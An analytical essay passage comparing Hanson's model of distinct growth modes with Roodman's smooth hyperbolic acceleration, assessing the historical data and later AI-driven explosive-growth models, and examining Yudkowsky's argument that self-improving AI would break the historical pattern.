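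Roodman's model, the best-developed version of smooth acceleration, fits the data badly in two periods. To test it, he repeatedly refitted it to the data before a given date, simulated thousands of paths forward, and checked where the real figure fell among them. World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the model had by then been refitted to data from the earlier part of the boom. Three such results in a row are very unlikely to be chance, and Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. All four figures since 1990 are unusually low compared with the simulations. The model therefore fails to predict the industrial revolution, which is one of Hanson's transitions, and the recent slowdown, which Hanson's CES model also fails to predict.

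Roodman's model does even worse with prehistory. When he started it at one million BC, it put the chance that humanity would never take off at 98%. He prefers to start in 10,000 BC, partly because the evolution of language may have changed how growth worked. But that is a concession to Hanson's view, since it means at least one change in human history was too fundamental for a single equation to cover.

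The two models have not been compared fairly. Hanson compared his modes with a hyperbola that did not allow for shocks. Roodman compared his model with a single constant growth rate, which he easily rejected, rather than with a series of modes.

### Whether growth was speeding up before 1700

Everyone in this debate agrees that growth accelerated in the last few centuries, but they disagree about whether it was already accelerating during the farming era. If the acceleration was a smooth process, growth must already have been speeding up then. In Hanson's model, the growth rate hardly changes between about 3000 BC and the first effects of industry.

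Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, looked for the earlier acceleration and found very little evidence of it. Most premodern estimates were extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. The best-grounded datasets, which archaeologists had built from radiocarbon dates, were, if anything, weak evidence against a steady acceleration. When Garfinkel fitted a version of von Foerster's equation to population data up to 1700, B came out between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes 0, which means exponential growth, and just excludes Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel put little weight on this result because he did not trust the data. He concluded that a one-off change around the industrial revolution explained the evidence at least as well.

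Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended smooth acceleration in an exchange under Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the figures between AD 1 and 1500 were too noisy to use, and showed how much the case for acceleration depends on them. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000-fold. Nobody believes it grew that much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase, which is much more believable and requires little or no acceleration. Even the fivefold figure does not count against Hanson's model, because growth in that model also speeds up within that period, when farming took over around 5000 BC.

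Christiano thought that without this evidence people should use the simpler model, with fewer parameters. He said that a series of three exponentials fits the data after 1500 terribly. This is true of a plain sum of three exponentials, so Hanson needed a fourth mode or an adjustable CES power. Both add parameters, so the complaint about simplicity still applies to Hanson's model.

Garfinkel answered that farming and industrial economies differ too much for one equation to be the natural starting point. Before industry, most production was agricultural, energy came from plants and animals, goods and news travelled at the speed of wind or horses, and organized research hardly existed. Christiano replied that if many separate things determine the growth rate, and they change at different times, total growth should rise smoothly. A sudden change requires a reason for them all to change together.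 Garfinkel thought that they had all changed within a few centuries and had probably triggered one another. He cited as an example Robert Allen's account of England, in which trade raised wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines led to more research. He admitted that such accounts are never entirely satisfying.

Garfinkel doubted the hyperbola, but he did not favor Hanson's model either. He called the three exponentials the neatest alternative, but thought it more likely that growth in each era was messy, with a rough upper limit on its speed. Such a history would still have transitions between eras, but the eras would lack the characteristic doubling times that Hanson's forecasts need.

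Roodman replied that any curve fits any data if the differences can be called "errors", so a claim about fit means little until someone says how the errors should behave. Usually they are required to be unrelated to one another. An S-curve that levels off in 1950, for instance, would be too low at every later date while population kept rising, and that run of errors in one direction would show that the curve is wrong. Kremer had checked for such patterns, but Garfinkel and Hanson had not. Hanson's model would probably fail the check because of its centuries-long fluctuations. Roodman's model also fails, as the run of high values in the nineteenth century shows. Roodman added that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether B equals 1, although any value above 0 eventually leads to infinity. Garfinkel accepted the criticism.

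### The reliability of the early estimates

The HYDE database, which climate modellers use for historical population, gives the uncertainty of its estimates as 1% for the year 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Roodman tested how much this mattered by raising all the early figures together and then lowering them together, and B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This suggests that errors in the same direction matter little, but Christiano's example shows that a mistake at a single date can create or remove an acceleration.

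Agreement among the sources is also weaker evidence than it seems. Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than about 30% where they overlap, but Roodman attributes this largely to authors copying and adjusting each other's numbers. A reader of Overcoming Bias raised a related worry that the estimators may have filled gaps in the data by assuming exponential growth. If so, an exponential model would fit well because of that assumption.

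Roodman objects that De Long's income figures rely on a link with population growth from a period when incomes were escaping from subsistence, which may make it a poor guide to other periods. The figures also differ from the estimates Angus Maddison later published. Maddison estimates that average income fell slightly from $467 in AD 1 to $453 in 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500. De Long's method gives a rise from $404 to $494 in the first thousand years and very little growth afterwards. Roodman also asks why the adjustment for new and better goods should start only in 1800, since goods in many places had also improved over the previous thousand years.

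The hunting mode has the weakest support. Its growth looks steady only because Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million people falls close to Hanson's curve. Roodman found that this figure does not follow from Weiss's own calculation, which assumed 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres. That comes to 9.65 million people. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake. If the larger number were right, there would have been more people in 750,000 BC than in 10,000 BC, and no steady growth to explain. The starting figure of 10,000 people is also doubtful, because the genetic evidence behind it concerns only the ancestors of people today, and other humans may have been alive at the time.

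Archaeologists have also found little sign of steady growth among foragers. Dow and Reed (2008), in *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, explain that the usual population estimates multiply the area people lived in by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. Such estimates rise whenever people reach a new continent, even if they bring no better tools. A more informative test is whether density rose within one region. In the studies they review, from western and northern Europe, Peru, Australia and Tasmania, density often stayed flat for thousands of years or moved up and down with the climate. The evidence from coastal Peru doesn't rule out slow exponential growth, but rising seas may have destroyed the older sites there. They conclude that population growth before farming typically hovered around zero, with occasional jumps after the climate changed.

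Dow and Reed undermine Hanson's interpretation of his doubling time, but this evidence does not directly refute the figure itself. A population that doubles every 224,000 years grows by only 3% in 10,000 years, which no excavation could detect. Ten thousand people could become four million at the same average growth rate through steady improvement, or through long stagnation broken by migrations and a few periods of good climate. Only steady improvement would make foraging a growth mode in Hanson's sense.

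### What Hanson said would count against him

Hanson proposed a way to check his model against prehistory in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias. If he was right, foragers' capacities grew fairly smoothly for the whole era, even if disasters sometimes stopped people from using them, and growth then accelerated gradually from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. Many archaeologists believed instead that human behaviour went through a revolution about 50,000 years ago. If that revolution was on the scale of farming or industry, it would contradict the model, which has no transition at that date.

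He thought the latest findings supported his view. A study of South African stone tools suggested that hunters had made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than previously thought. A 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained many objects typical of much later villages. Many archaeologists had begun to suspect that apparent revolutions came from gaps in the archaeological record or from changing conditions.

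Readers of Overcoming Bias were not convinced. One hoped that Hanson would in future announce his tests before seeing the data. Another pointed out that the case for a revolution rests on cave paintings, sculptures and burials, not on the complexity of tools, and that the only site in the report with that kind of evidence was about 19,000 years old, which is consistent with the revolution. Dow and Reed also consider the change in tools after about 45,000 years ago sharp enough to call a "revolution". They add that the new tools took tens of thousands of years to spread and did not lead to sustained growth, so the change would not be a transition by Hanson's definition.

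Another difficulty with the test is that Hanson's fitted model lacks the gradual acceleration he describes in the post. With the CES parameters, growth in 10,000 BC is only about 2% faster than the pure hunting rate, and 100,000 years ago the difference is negligible. Almost all of the change happens within a couple of thousand years of 4856 BC. In the paper he called the farming transition sharp and the industrial one smooth, while in the post he expects them to be about equally smooth. Early signs of village life 20,000 years ago therefore support the account in the post, but not the fitted curve that produced the 1.7% error.

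The post also predicts that within roughly a century, the world economy will shift, over about five years, to doubling every month or faster. That shift would be hard to mistake for anything else, but if it doesn't happen, nobody will know for a long time.

### What separate modes and smooth acceleration mean for the takeover question

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, compared the two readings in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes. His best guess was that the data fit continuous acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously, and that a perfect record might show some periods that fit each reading. He thought both readings made an economic explosion this century plausible, but found Hanson's argument for it less straightforward because there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern in their timing or speed. Roodman observes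 that a succession of faster and faster modes would reach infinity in a finite time, as continuous acceleration would. It therefore makes little difference to the claim that growth could speed up again which model is right.

Smooth acceleration makes more difference to Hanson's case against a local takeover. It supports him in one way, because it too describes the whole world economy, and Kremer's mechanism works only if ideas spread to everyone. But it leaves no separate transitions for him to compare. Britain would still have industrialized before Japan, and one could still ask how much it gained by going first. However, there would be less reason to treat Britain's lead and the first farmers' lead as two examples of one kind of event, and to expect a third.

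A curve of total world product also can't show which groups were growing. Christiano suggested in his exchange with Garfinkel that an apparent jump in world growth may come from a small group that has been outgrowing everyone else for some time. The jump appears only once the group has become a large part of the total. The same total could come from a new technique that everybody adopted at about the same time. Hanson's modes would fit equally well in both cases, although the first is much closer to what Yudkowsky feared.

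## From past transitions to a forecast about machine intelligence

Hanson's equations don't determine when a new growth mode will start or how fast it will grow. To forecast the next one, he had to assume that something stays similar from one transition to the next. In his 2000 paper, he chose two quantities, the factor by which the doubling time shrinks at a transition and the number of times world product doubles before the next transition. He treated the values of each quantity as draws from a fixed distribution, so the past values are a small sample of the possible future ones.

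In the CES model, the pure industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Earlier transitions sped up growth by factors of 144, 152 and 246. Allowing for rounding, dividing 329 weeks by each factor gives Hanson's three estimates of the next doubling time: 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The sum of exponentials gives a much wider range. In its industrial mode, the economy doubles every 15 years, and its past speedups include a 15-fold jump into the unnamed 58-year mode and a 4-fold jump out of it. Hanson's estimates from this model are 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, so the longest is 80 times the shortest. The two models fit the data about equally well, so the other model's narrower range comes mostly from the choice of formula.

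He estimated dates by asking when industry would have doubled as often as each earlier mode did:

| What Hanson counted | As many doublings as farming | As many as hunting | As many as animal brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| World product, sum of exponentials | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |
| World product, CES model | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| The mode's own term, CES model | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

A comparison with the 58-year mode gives another date, 1963. Three of the ten dates had therefore passed before Hanson wrote the paper.

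The bottom row can be reproduced by counting doublings. The farming term doubled about 7.6 times between 4856 BC and 2020, when industry overtakes it in the model. At 6.3 years each, 7.6 industrial doublings take 48 years, which gives 2067 or 2068. The fit to data up to 1900 put the crossing at about 2060 instead, which would move the forecast to around 2110.

Hanson also plotted what a transition might look like if it first became noticeable in 2041. He gave the new mode a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and made the transition as gradual as the one to industry. In 2041 the growth rate is only 6% higher than before (5.3% a year, say, instead of 5%), and in 2040 the difference is under 0.4%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040. Hanson thought growth would reach physical limits within a few decades at most. Even a mode that doubled only every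 two years would be over in forty years if it lasted for twenty doublings.

### The arithmetic of "a week to a month"

Hanson simplified the forecast in a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum. The farming economy had grown about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 60 times as fast as the farming economy. World product had doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven times in the farming era and ten times so far in the industrial era. If the next transition resembled the ones to farming and industry, he wrote, the economy would soon double every week to month instead of every 15 years. If it was also as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear sign of the transition and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

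Hanson's range does not follow from the figures he gives. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives 13 weeks, and dividing it by 250 gives about 3 weeks. He probably started from the 6.3-year doubling time of his CES model, which the article does not mention. Dividing that by 60 and by 250 gives 5.5 weeks and 1.3 weeks, close to the range he printed. However, the 60-fold speedup applies only if industry doubles every 15 years. If it doubles every 6.3 years, it grows 144 times as fast as farming did.

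The article's date has the same problem. Hanson wrote that if industry lasted for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next transition would come around 2075. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take 90 years and put the transition in 2098. The CES model, in which growth keeps speeding up, gives 2072.

Using one doubling time throughout each calculation gives these results:

| Doubling time of the industrial economy | Past speedups | Next doubling time |
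|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years (CES model) | 144 and 246 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| 15 years (Hanson's usual figure) | 60 and 250 | 3 to 13 weeks |
| 19 years (actual growth, 2000 to 2019) | 48 and 246 | 4 to 21 weeks |

Slower industrial growth affects the forecast twice, because it makes the last speedup smaller and means the next one starts from a lower growth rate. The error changes the forecast by a factor of several, but even an economy that doubled every 21 weeks would grow more than fivefold in a year, which would still be extraordinary.

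### What two or three transitions can support

The sample is tiny, and Hanson did not always count the same events. The IEEE Spectrum article lists "perhaps five eras" because it includes the growth of the universe as an era before the growth of animal brains. Hanson admitted that these two eras were very speculative, and neither is a period of growth in world product.

If the speedups are independent draws from one distribution, the next is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three, whatever the distribution looks like. It therefore has only a one-in-three chance of falling between the two past speedups, 60 and 250. Counting the transition from brains to hunting, a speedup of about 150, raises the chance to one in two. This assumes that there will be another transition, and Hanson himself put the chance of the pattern breaking as high as 50%.

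The same reasoning weakens his suggestion that a transition is "overdue". If hunting lasted nine doublings and farming seven, there was already a one-in-three chance that industry would last for more doublings than either. Its ten doublings so far are therefore unremarkable and are little help in predicting when the era will end.

The record does support keeping open the possibility of much faster growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, called this attitude the "ignorance story". World product first grew by more than 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, by more than 0.3% around 1400 and by more than 3% shortly after 1900. At each of those dates, a forecaster who treated the highest rate yet seen as a ceiling would have been wrong. Anyone who reads history as a series of jumps in growth also needs a reason to think there will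 be no more.

Economists have generally been more confident that growth will stay slow. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the organizers showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century and didn't ask about advanced AI.

### Why Hanson expected machine labour to be the cause

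A decade earlier, Hanson had doubted that any single technology could start such a boom. In his 1998 paper on investment, he argued that competing investors start each project as soon as it promises an ordinary return, so making some good projects much better does little for growth. A technology would have to raise the return on the worst project investors would still fund, which means it would have to improve almost every kind of capital. For example, he argued that generating electricity for almost nothing would make little difference at first, because consumers pay mostly for delivery.

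In IEEE Spectrum he used the same test to eliminate candidates. Farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction were each a small part of a rich economy. Even radical nanotechnology would only make capital cheap for manufacturing, which was less than 10% of American output. Labour was a much larger part. Two thirds of income went directly to wages, and much of the remaining third paid for labour indirectly, since corporate profits largely reflect earlier work by entrepreneurs.

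Machines had been replacing workers for centuries without causing explosive economic growth, so Hanson had to explain why machine intelligence would be different. He imagined all the tasks in the economy as a landscape partly covered by an ocean. People do the tasks on high ground best, such as gourmet cooking. Machines do the tasks underwater, and people and machines are equally good at those on the shore. As machines become cheaper or smarter, the water rises to cover more tasks.

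Machines hurt the people whose tasks they take over. But most tasks complement one another, so better machine work also makes the remaining human work more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of stable hands and saddle makers but raised the pay of machinists and designers. Hanson thought the gains to other workers had outweighed the losses so far because machines had displaced relatively few people.

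This could change if the water reached a wide plateau, where a small further rise would flood a huge number of tasks at once. Hanson expected such a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were brain emulations, the route he thought most likely, because an emulation would be about as good as a person at most tasks. How sudden his transition would be therefore depends partly on the kind of machine. Machines that were brilliant at some tasks and poor at others would take over work a few tasks at a time.

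He gave three reasons why growth would then accelerate, none of which requires machines smarter than people. First, factories can make a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can produce a human one, which by itself "could easily double or quadruple growth rates". Second, the cost of computing falls much faster than the economy grows, so workers made of computers would keep getting cheaper. Third, a faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on improving them, so they would improve sooner.

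These reasons are not enough to support a doubling time of weeks. Going from 15 years to one month is a 180-fold speedup, and producing workers quickly accounts for at most a factor of four. Falling computer prices might shorten the doubling time to a couple of years, about as fast as computers were improving. Any further speedup depends on computers improving faster still, and Hanson did not estimate how much faster.

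Hanson's own formal model also predicts much slower growth than his historical forecast. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, summarize a 2001 version in which growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40% once machines do most jobs. The economy would then double about every two years, an eightfold speedup instead of the 60-fold or 250-fold speedup in the historical forecast. Hanson had chosen conservative values for the model, and in the 2000 paper he said that such models might allow a doubling time of a year or "even much less". But only the record of past transitions, which is a separate argument from the case for machine labour, leads to a doubling time of weeks.

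### What later growth models require

Economists who have since studied AI and growth usually call growth "explosive" when world product rises by more than 30% a year. At 30%, world product doubles every 2.6 years, which is about thirty times as long as a one-month doubling time. A model that allows explosive growth therefore supports Hanson's view that machine intelligence could speed up growth, but not necessarily his forecast of how fast that growth would be.

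Davidson uses Kremer's loop between people and ideas to explain why growth accelerated in the past but held steady over the last century. The loop sped up growth for most of history but broke after about 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. More output no longer meant more people, and growth per head in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year.

Machines that can do any human job would restore the loop, because an economy could use its output to build more workers. Davidson's condition is that AI greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including research and the introduction of new technologies. He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving this century above 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth above one third, which gave him a chance of more than 10% that both would happen.

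Davidson agrees with Hanson about the importance of labour but not about the shape of growth afterwards. Like Roodman, he finds steady growth hard to explain. Most models produce it only if some parameter has exactly the right value. If the value is slightly higher, output heads towards infinity, and if it is slightly lower, growth fades. The next era therefore need not settle at a fixed doubling time, whereas each of Hanson's modes does.

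Erdil and Besiroglu state the condition for accelerating growth as a formula. Let β measure the returns to physical inputs, so that twice as many machines, including AI workers, multiply output by 2^β. Let r measure the returns to research, so that a lasting doubling of research effort eventually multiplies productivity by 2^r. Growth accelerates when

β + r > 1

They take r to be about 0.32, from a study of American productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. If β is 1, doubling everything multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. The larger economy can then afford more than twice as many machines and researchers in the next round. Growth accelerates for any β above 0.68, so it can accelerate even when the inputs have fairly strong diminishing returns.

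They also show that growth could be explosive without any new technology, if AI workers are cheap enough. Their condition is

c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one person's work, and s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimated c at about $15,000, using 2023 hardware prices and a best guess at how much computation a human brain performs. An economy would then need to invest only 20% of its output, which is normal for a rich country. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, c is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all of its output. They left out the cost of robot bodies, though they also expected hardware prices to halve about every two and a half years.

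Growth in this version is steady instead of accelerating, so it resembles one of Hanson's modes, but its speed depends on the price of a worker and not on past transitions. With 20% of output invested, the same formula implies that an AI worker would have to cost roughly $130 for the economy to double every month. This is far outside the conditions for which anyone has evidence, but it gives some idea of what would have to be true for Hanson's forecast to hold.

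*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of these models, which treats the economy as a network of sectors. Better technology in one sector speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas.

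*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to cross the threshold for explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. An economy just over the threshold might still take many decades to reach very fast growth. The 13% figure also depends on the assumption that slow progress in human tasks never holds back the rest. Anton Korinek, one of the four economists, now heads economic studies of AI at the Anthropic Institute but did this research at the University of Virginia.

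### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The models of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu already account for ideas getting harder to find, which is why r is 0.32 and not higher. Bloom's group found that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must keep doubling its research effort to maintain steady growth. Critics often raise this trend as an objection, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) uses the Bloom finding against both models.

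A better argument in the same critique is that 0.32 may not last. Nobody has measured the returns to research with billions of artificial researchers, and they might fall towards zero. The condition would then require β to exceed 1, which few economists would accept. Returns in one business may also not carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria that keeps improving its methods eventually sells people all the pizza they want, and they turn to hamburgers, for which its discoveries may be useless. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* therefore predicts a temporary burst of faster growth, and its author struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year.

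Bottlenecks are the more serious difficulty. If making something takes many steps and each is necessary, improving most of them leaves the rest in control of the pace. Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for this too. Suppose that machines can supply unlimited work on some tasks, and that people shift to the fraction f that remains. Output is then multiplied by f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly the tasks need one another. With ρ at −1, near the strong end of the estimates they cite, the results are:

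| Share of tasks that machines do | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.04 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 10,000 |

Nearly all the gain comes at the end. Growth would average more than 30% a year if the 100-fold increase took less than about 17 years, but under 5% if it took a century. Assuming unlimited machine work is also generous, since Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that all the world's computers in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

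The Stanford economist Jones (2026) comes to a similar conclusion in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that limit growth while people still do them, and that this delays the large gains. For example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. In Hanson's landscape, these tasks are the peaks still above the water, and they would limit how fast the economy grows.

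Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use American history to try to measure the effect. They find that, within individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation helps by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. According to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their Princeton talk, automation accounts for about half of past growth. Jones and Tonetti's paper is a draft, and they warn that its numbers may change.

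Their projections vary widely with the assumed pace of automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a projection in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in their fastest scenario. The blogger himself expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. Even growth of 30% a year is far slower than a doubling every few months.

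Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important in the economics of AI, but reply that machines can overcome the drag if they take over new tasks quickly enough. Their most dramatic result comes from a simulation that omits bottlenecks. In it, machines do all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output heads to infinity within six years.

If bottlenecks are weak, this result would count against Hanson's claim that no change to one small sector could transform the economy. Software research is a small sector, but unlike advances in mining or construction, better software makes the artificial researchers themselves more productive. In the same model, automating a task in computer hardware research contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods.

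## Yudkowsky's objection that the causes of growth would change

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones. Yudkowsky objected that until now, inventions have come from natural selection or the human brain and have hardly changed either. But an AI able to redesign itself would get better at inventing with each improvement, so he saw no reason for its growth to follow a curve fitted to the growth of foraging, farming and industrial societies.

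Yudkowsky first made this objection on 23 June 2008 in "Optimization and the Singularity", a blog post that appears in his ebook with Hanson as "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". He returned to it that November in "The Weak Inside View", "Observing Optimization" and "Life's Story Continues". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) restated it in economic terms.

### The protected meta level

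Yudkowsky treats evolution and thought as two kinds of optimization, by which he means hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging a car's parts would almost never produce a vehicle of any kind, let alone one as good as the original. The less likely a design is to turn up by chance, the more optimization power it takes to produce. Yudkowsky measures this power in bits, each of which halves the chance, so a forty-bit design would turn up about once in a trillion random tries.

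He then distinguishes the "object level", which is what an optimizer produces, from the "meta level", which is the optimizer's own structure. Before humans, the object level included cats and butterflies, while the meta level was a short cycle of mutation, recombination and reproduction. A cat is far more complicated than that cycle but has almost no effect on it. Its brain also optimizes by learning, but what a cat learns is lost when it dies. Human brains were the first that could design almost anything and pass the results on.

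Even so, human inventions have changed their inventors very little. Writing and science gave people better ways to use their brains, but those brains have the same parts as the brains of the first farmers. Yudkowsky uses the term "protected meta level" for the part of an optimizing process that its own products don't change. He compares history to a search by someone jumping from island to island. Good islands tend to lie near better ones, so the search can speed up even though the jumper's legs never get stronger. Occasionally an innovation changes the protected level and a faster epoch begins, as happened when sex added recombination to natural selection.

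This account offers a reason why growth would follow a regular curve for a long time and then change, which Hanson's equations don't explain. On this account, growth was regular within each period because the same optimizer was at work throughout. An AI that understood its own code well enough to rewrite it would have no such protected level, since the laws of physics would stay fixed but don't do the optimizing.

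One reader of *Optimization and the Singularity* replied that the brain does rewrite itself. Blind people use their visual cortex to read braille, for example, and the hippocampus grows in taxi drivers who memorize a city. The brain's protection from rewriting is therefore a matter of degree. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only that these changes not build on one another across generations, and they don't, because a taxi driver's children start with an ordinary hippocampus.

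### Folding the graph in on itself

Hanson plotted world output against time. Yudkowsky wanted to plot the optimization power going in against the optimized product coming out. The two graphs have the same shape as long as the optimizer stays the same, because it does the same amount of work every year. Their shapes differ once the product improves the optimizer, because each year's input is then larger than the last.

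In a comment on one of Hanson's November posts, Yudkowsky illustrated this with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, the graph of its position is a straight line. If its speed is proportional to the distance it has already travelled, the graph is exponential. He called this folding the graph in on itself. He claimed that folding any reasonable set of curves that fit the history of optimization gives a result that is either flat or explosive. In his view, a weak AI would make no progress, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, while an AI above some threshold would improve itself and so become better at finding the next improvement.

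Yudkowsky gave no equation, but a simple one helps to show what the claim requires. Let I be the AI's ability, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dI/dt = I^p

The power p measures how much a more able AI speeds up its own improvement. In the table, every case starts at I = 1, and one unit of time is how long the AI would take to double its ability at its initial pace.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
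|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,000 | |

Steady exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1. This supports Yudkowsky's doubt that a self-improving AI would settle into a new steady growth mode, and growth economists later reached a similar conclusion about whole economies. However, an AI that does not grow at a steady exponential rate need not explode. With p at 0.5, it keeps improving indefinitely, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Feedback alone therefore does not limit the outcomes to flat or explosive growth, and Yudkowsky also needs evidence that the returns to intelligence are high.

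Yudkowsky used human evolution as evidence against the suggestion that each further gain might require exponentially more work. He argued that natural selection had applied roughly constant pressure to our ancestors and had not needed exponentially more time for each gain. In the 2013 report, he added that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", partly because selection for intelligence had probably grown stronger along the way. If so, the later gains may have been harder than one would infer from the dates.

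Another reader of the 2008 post gave an example of returns that do run out. A simple method of sorting a list takes about n² steps for n items, while a good one takes about n log n. For a million items, the good method is some 50,000 times faster. But every method has to look at each item at least once, so no later method can be more than about 20 times faster than the good one. Human brains may be much further than that from the best possible design, as Yudkowsky believed, but neither he nor Hanson could say how far.

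### Faster engineers and smarter people

Yudkowsky's clearest example is Moore's law, the trend of the number of transistors on a chip doubling every 18 months to two years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil projected that this trend would continue at the same pace even after $1,000 bought a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky replied that human engineers had produced the trend while their neurons ran at a constant speed. If engineers thought a million times faster, chips ought to improve faster too. He did not predict how much faster, or even whether the new curve would be exponential, but said he would be "downright indignant" if progress slowed down.

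The 2013 report explains why he chose a million. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so physics should allow thinking to run about a million times faster. A mind at that speed would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, 18 months in 47 seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. Factories and experiments would still take time, so nobody should expect a new generation of chips every 47 seconds, but it would be just as strange if engineers who thought this fast still needed 18 calendar months.

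Yudkowsky also worked out what happens if the engineers run on the chips they design. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months and the third four and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into three years. This is hyperbolic growth again, and he did not believe it as a forecast, partly because the historical trend did not come from a fixed team. Intel had spent exponentially more money and researcher time on successive generations of chips, so some of the extra speed would only make up for chips becoming harder to improve. But chip performance had grown faster than the spending, so on these figures some acceleration would remain.

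Yudkowsky meant his second example to show that Hanson's forecast was absurd. He imagined a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. He could believe that these would reduce the economy's doubling time to about seven years, because the brain's structure would stay nearly the same. Yet Hanson seemed to predict a doubling time of one month whether the next innovation was a set of drugs or a superintelligence that rewrote its own code. Yudkowsky thought this was far too fast for the drugs and far too slow for the superintelligence.

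Hanson replied the same day, in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", that he had not claimed this. His estimate was unconditional, meaning it covered whatever the next big innovation turned out to be. He did not think every candidate would bring the same growth rate. He also pointed out that neither of them had said full AI would come next.

He could have gone further. An economy that went from doubling every 15 years to doubling every seven would not have entered a new growth mode in Hanson's sense, since earlier transitions sped up growth by a factor of 60 or more. The drugs would be one of the many innovations that start no transition, so the example weakens Hanson's argument less than it seems to.

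Hanson's averaging defence removes the contradiction but does not explain why his forecast range is so narrow. If different causes would bring very different growth rates, a forecast that covers all of them should be wide, yet his range of a week to a month spans only a factor of about four. He also expected machine intelligence to be the most likely cause, so he could not put much of the weight on milder innovations.

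### Hanson's test against the historical record

Hanson then used Yudkowsky's theory to predict past growth. As he understood it, growth depends most on which optimizer is dominant, whether natural selection, human brains with culture, or a full AI. Changes to the protected level, such as cells, sex, writing and science, matter less, and ordinary object-level innovations matter least. If so, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did.

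Growth rates do not support this. In the CES model, growth sped up about as much with the first humans as with industry, and less than with farming. The fossil record gave Yudkowsky little support either. Hanson took a list of five dramatic events, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 600 million years ago. At most two of them changed the protected level, and none was the arrival of a new optimizer.

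This test is weaker than it appears because the figure for humans is the least reliable of the three. That figure compares the growth of animal brains, measured from fossils, with the growth of the human population, so it does not measure the speedup of any single quantity. Hanson admitted that he did not know enough about the first humans to comment on what caused their transition.

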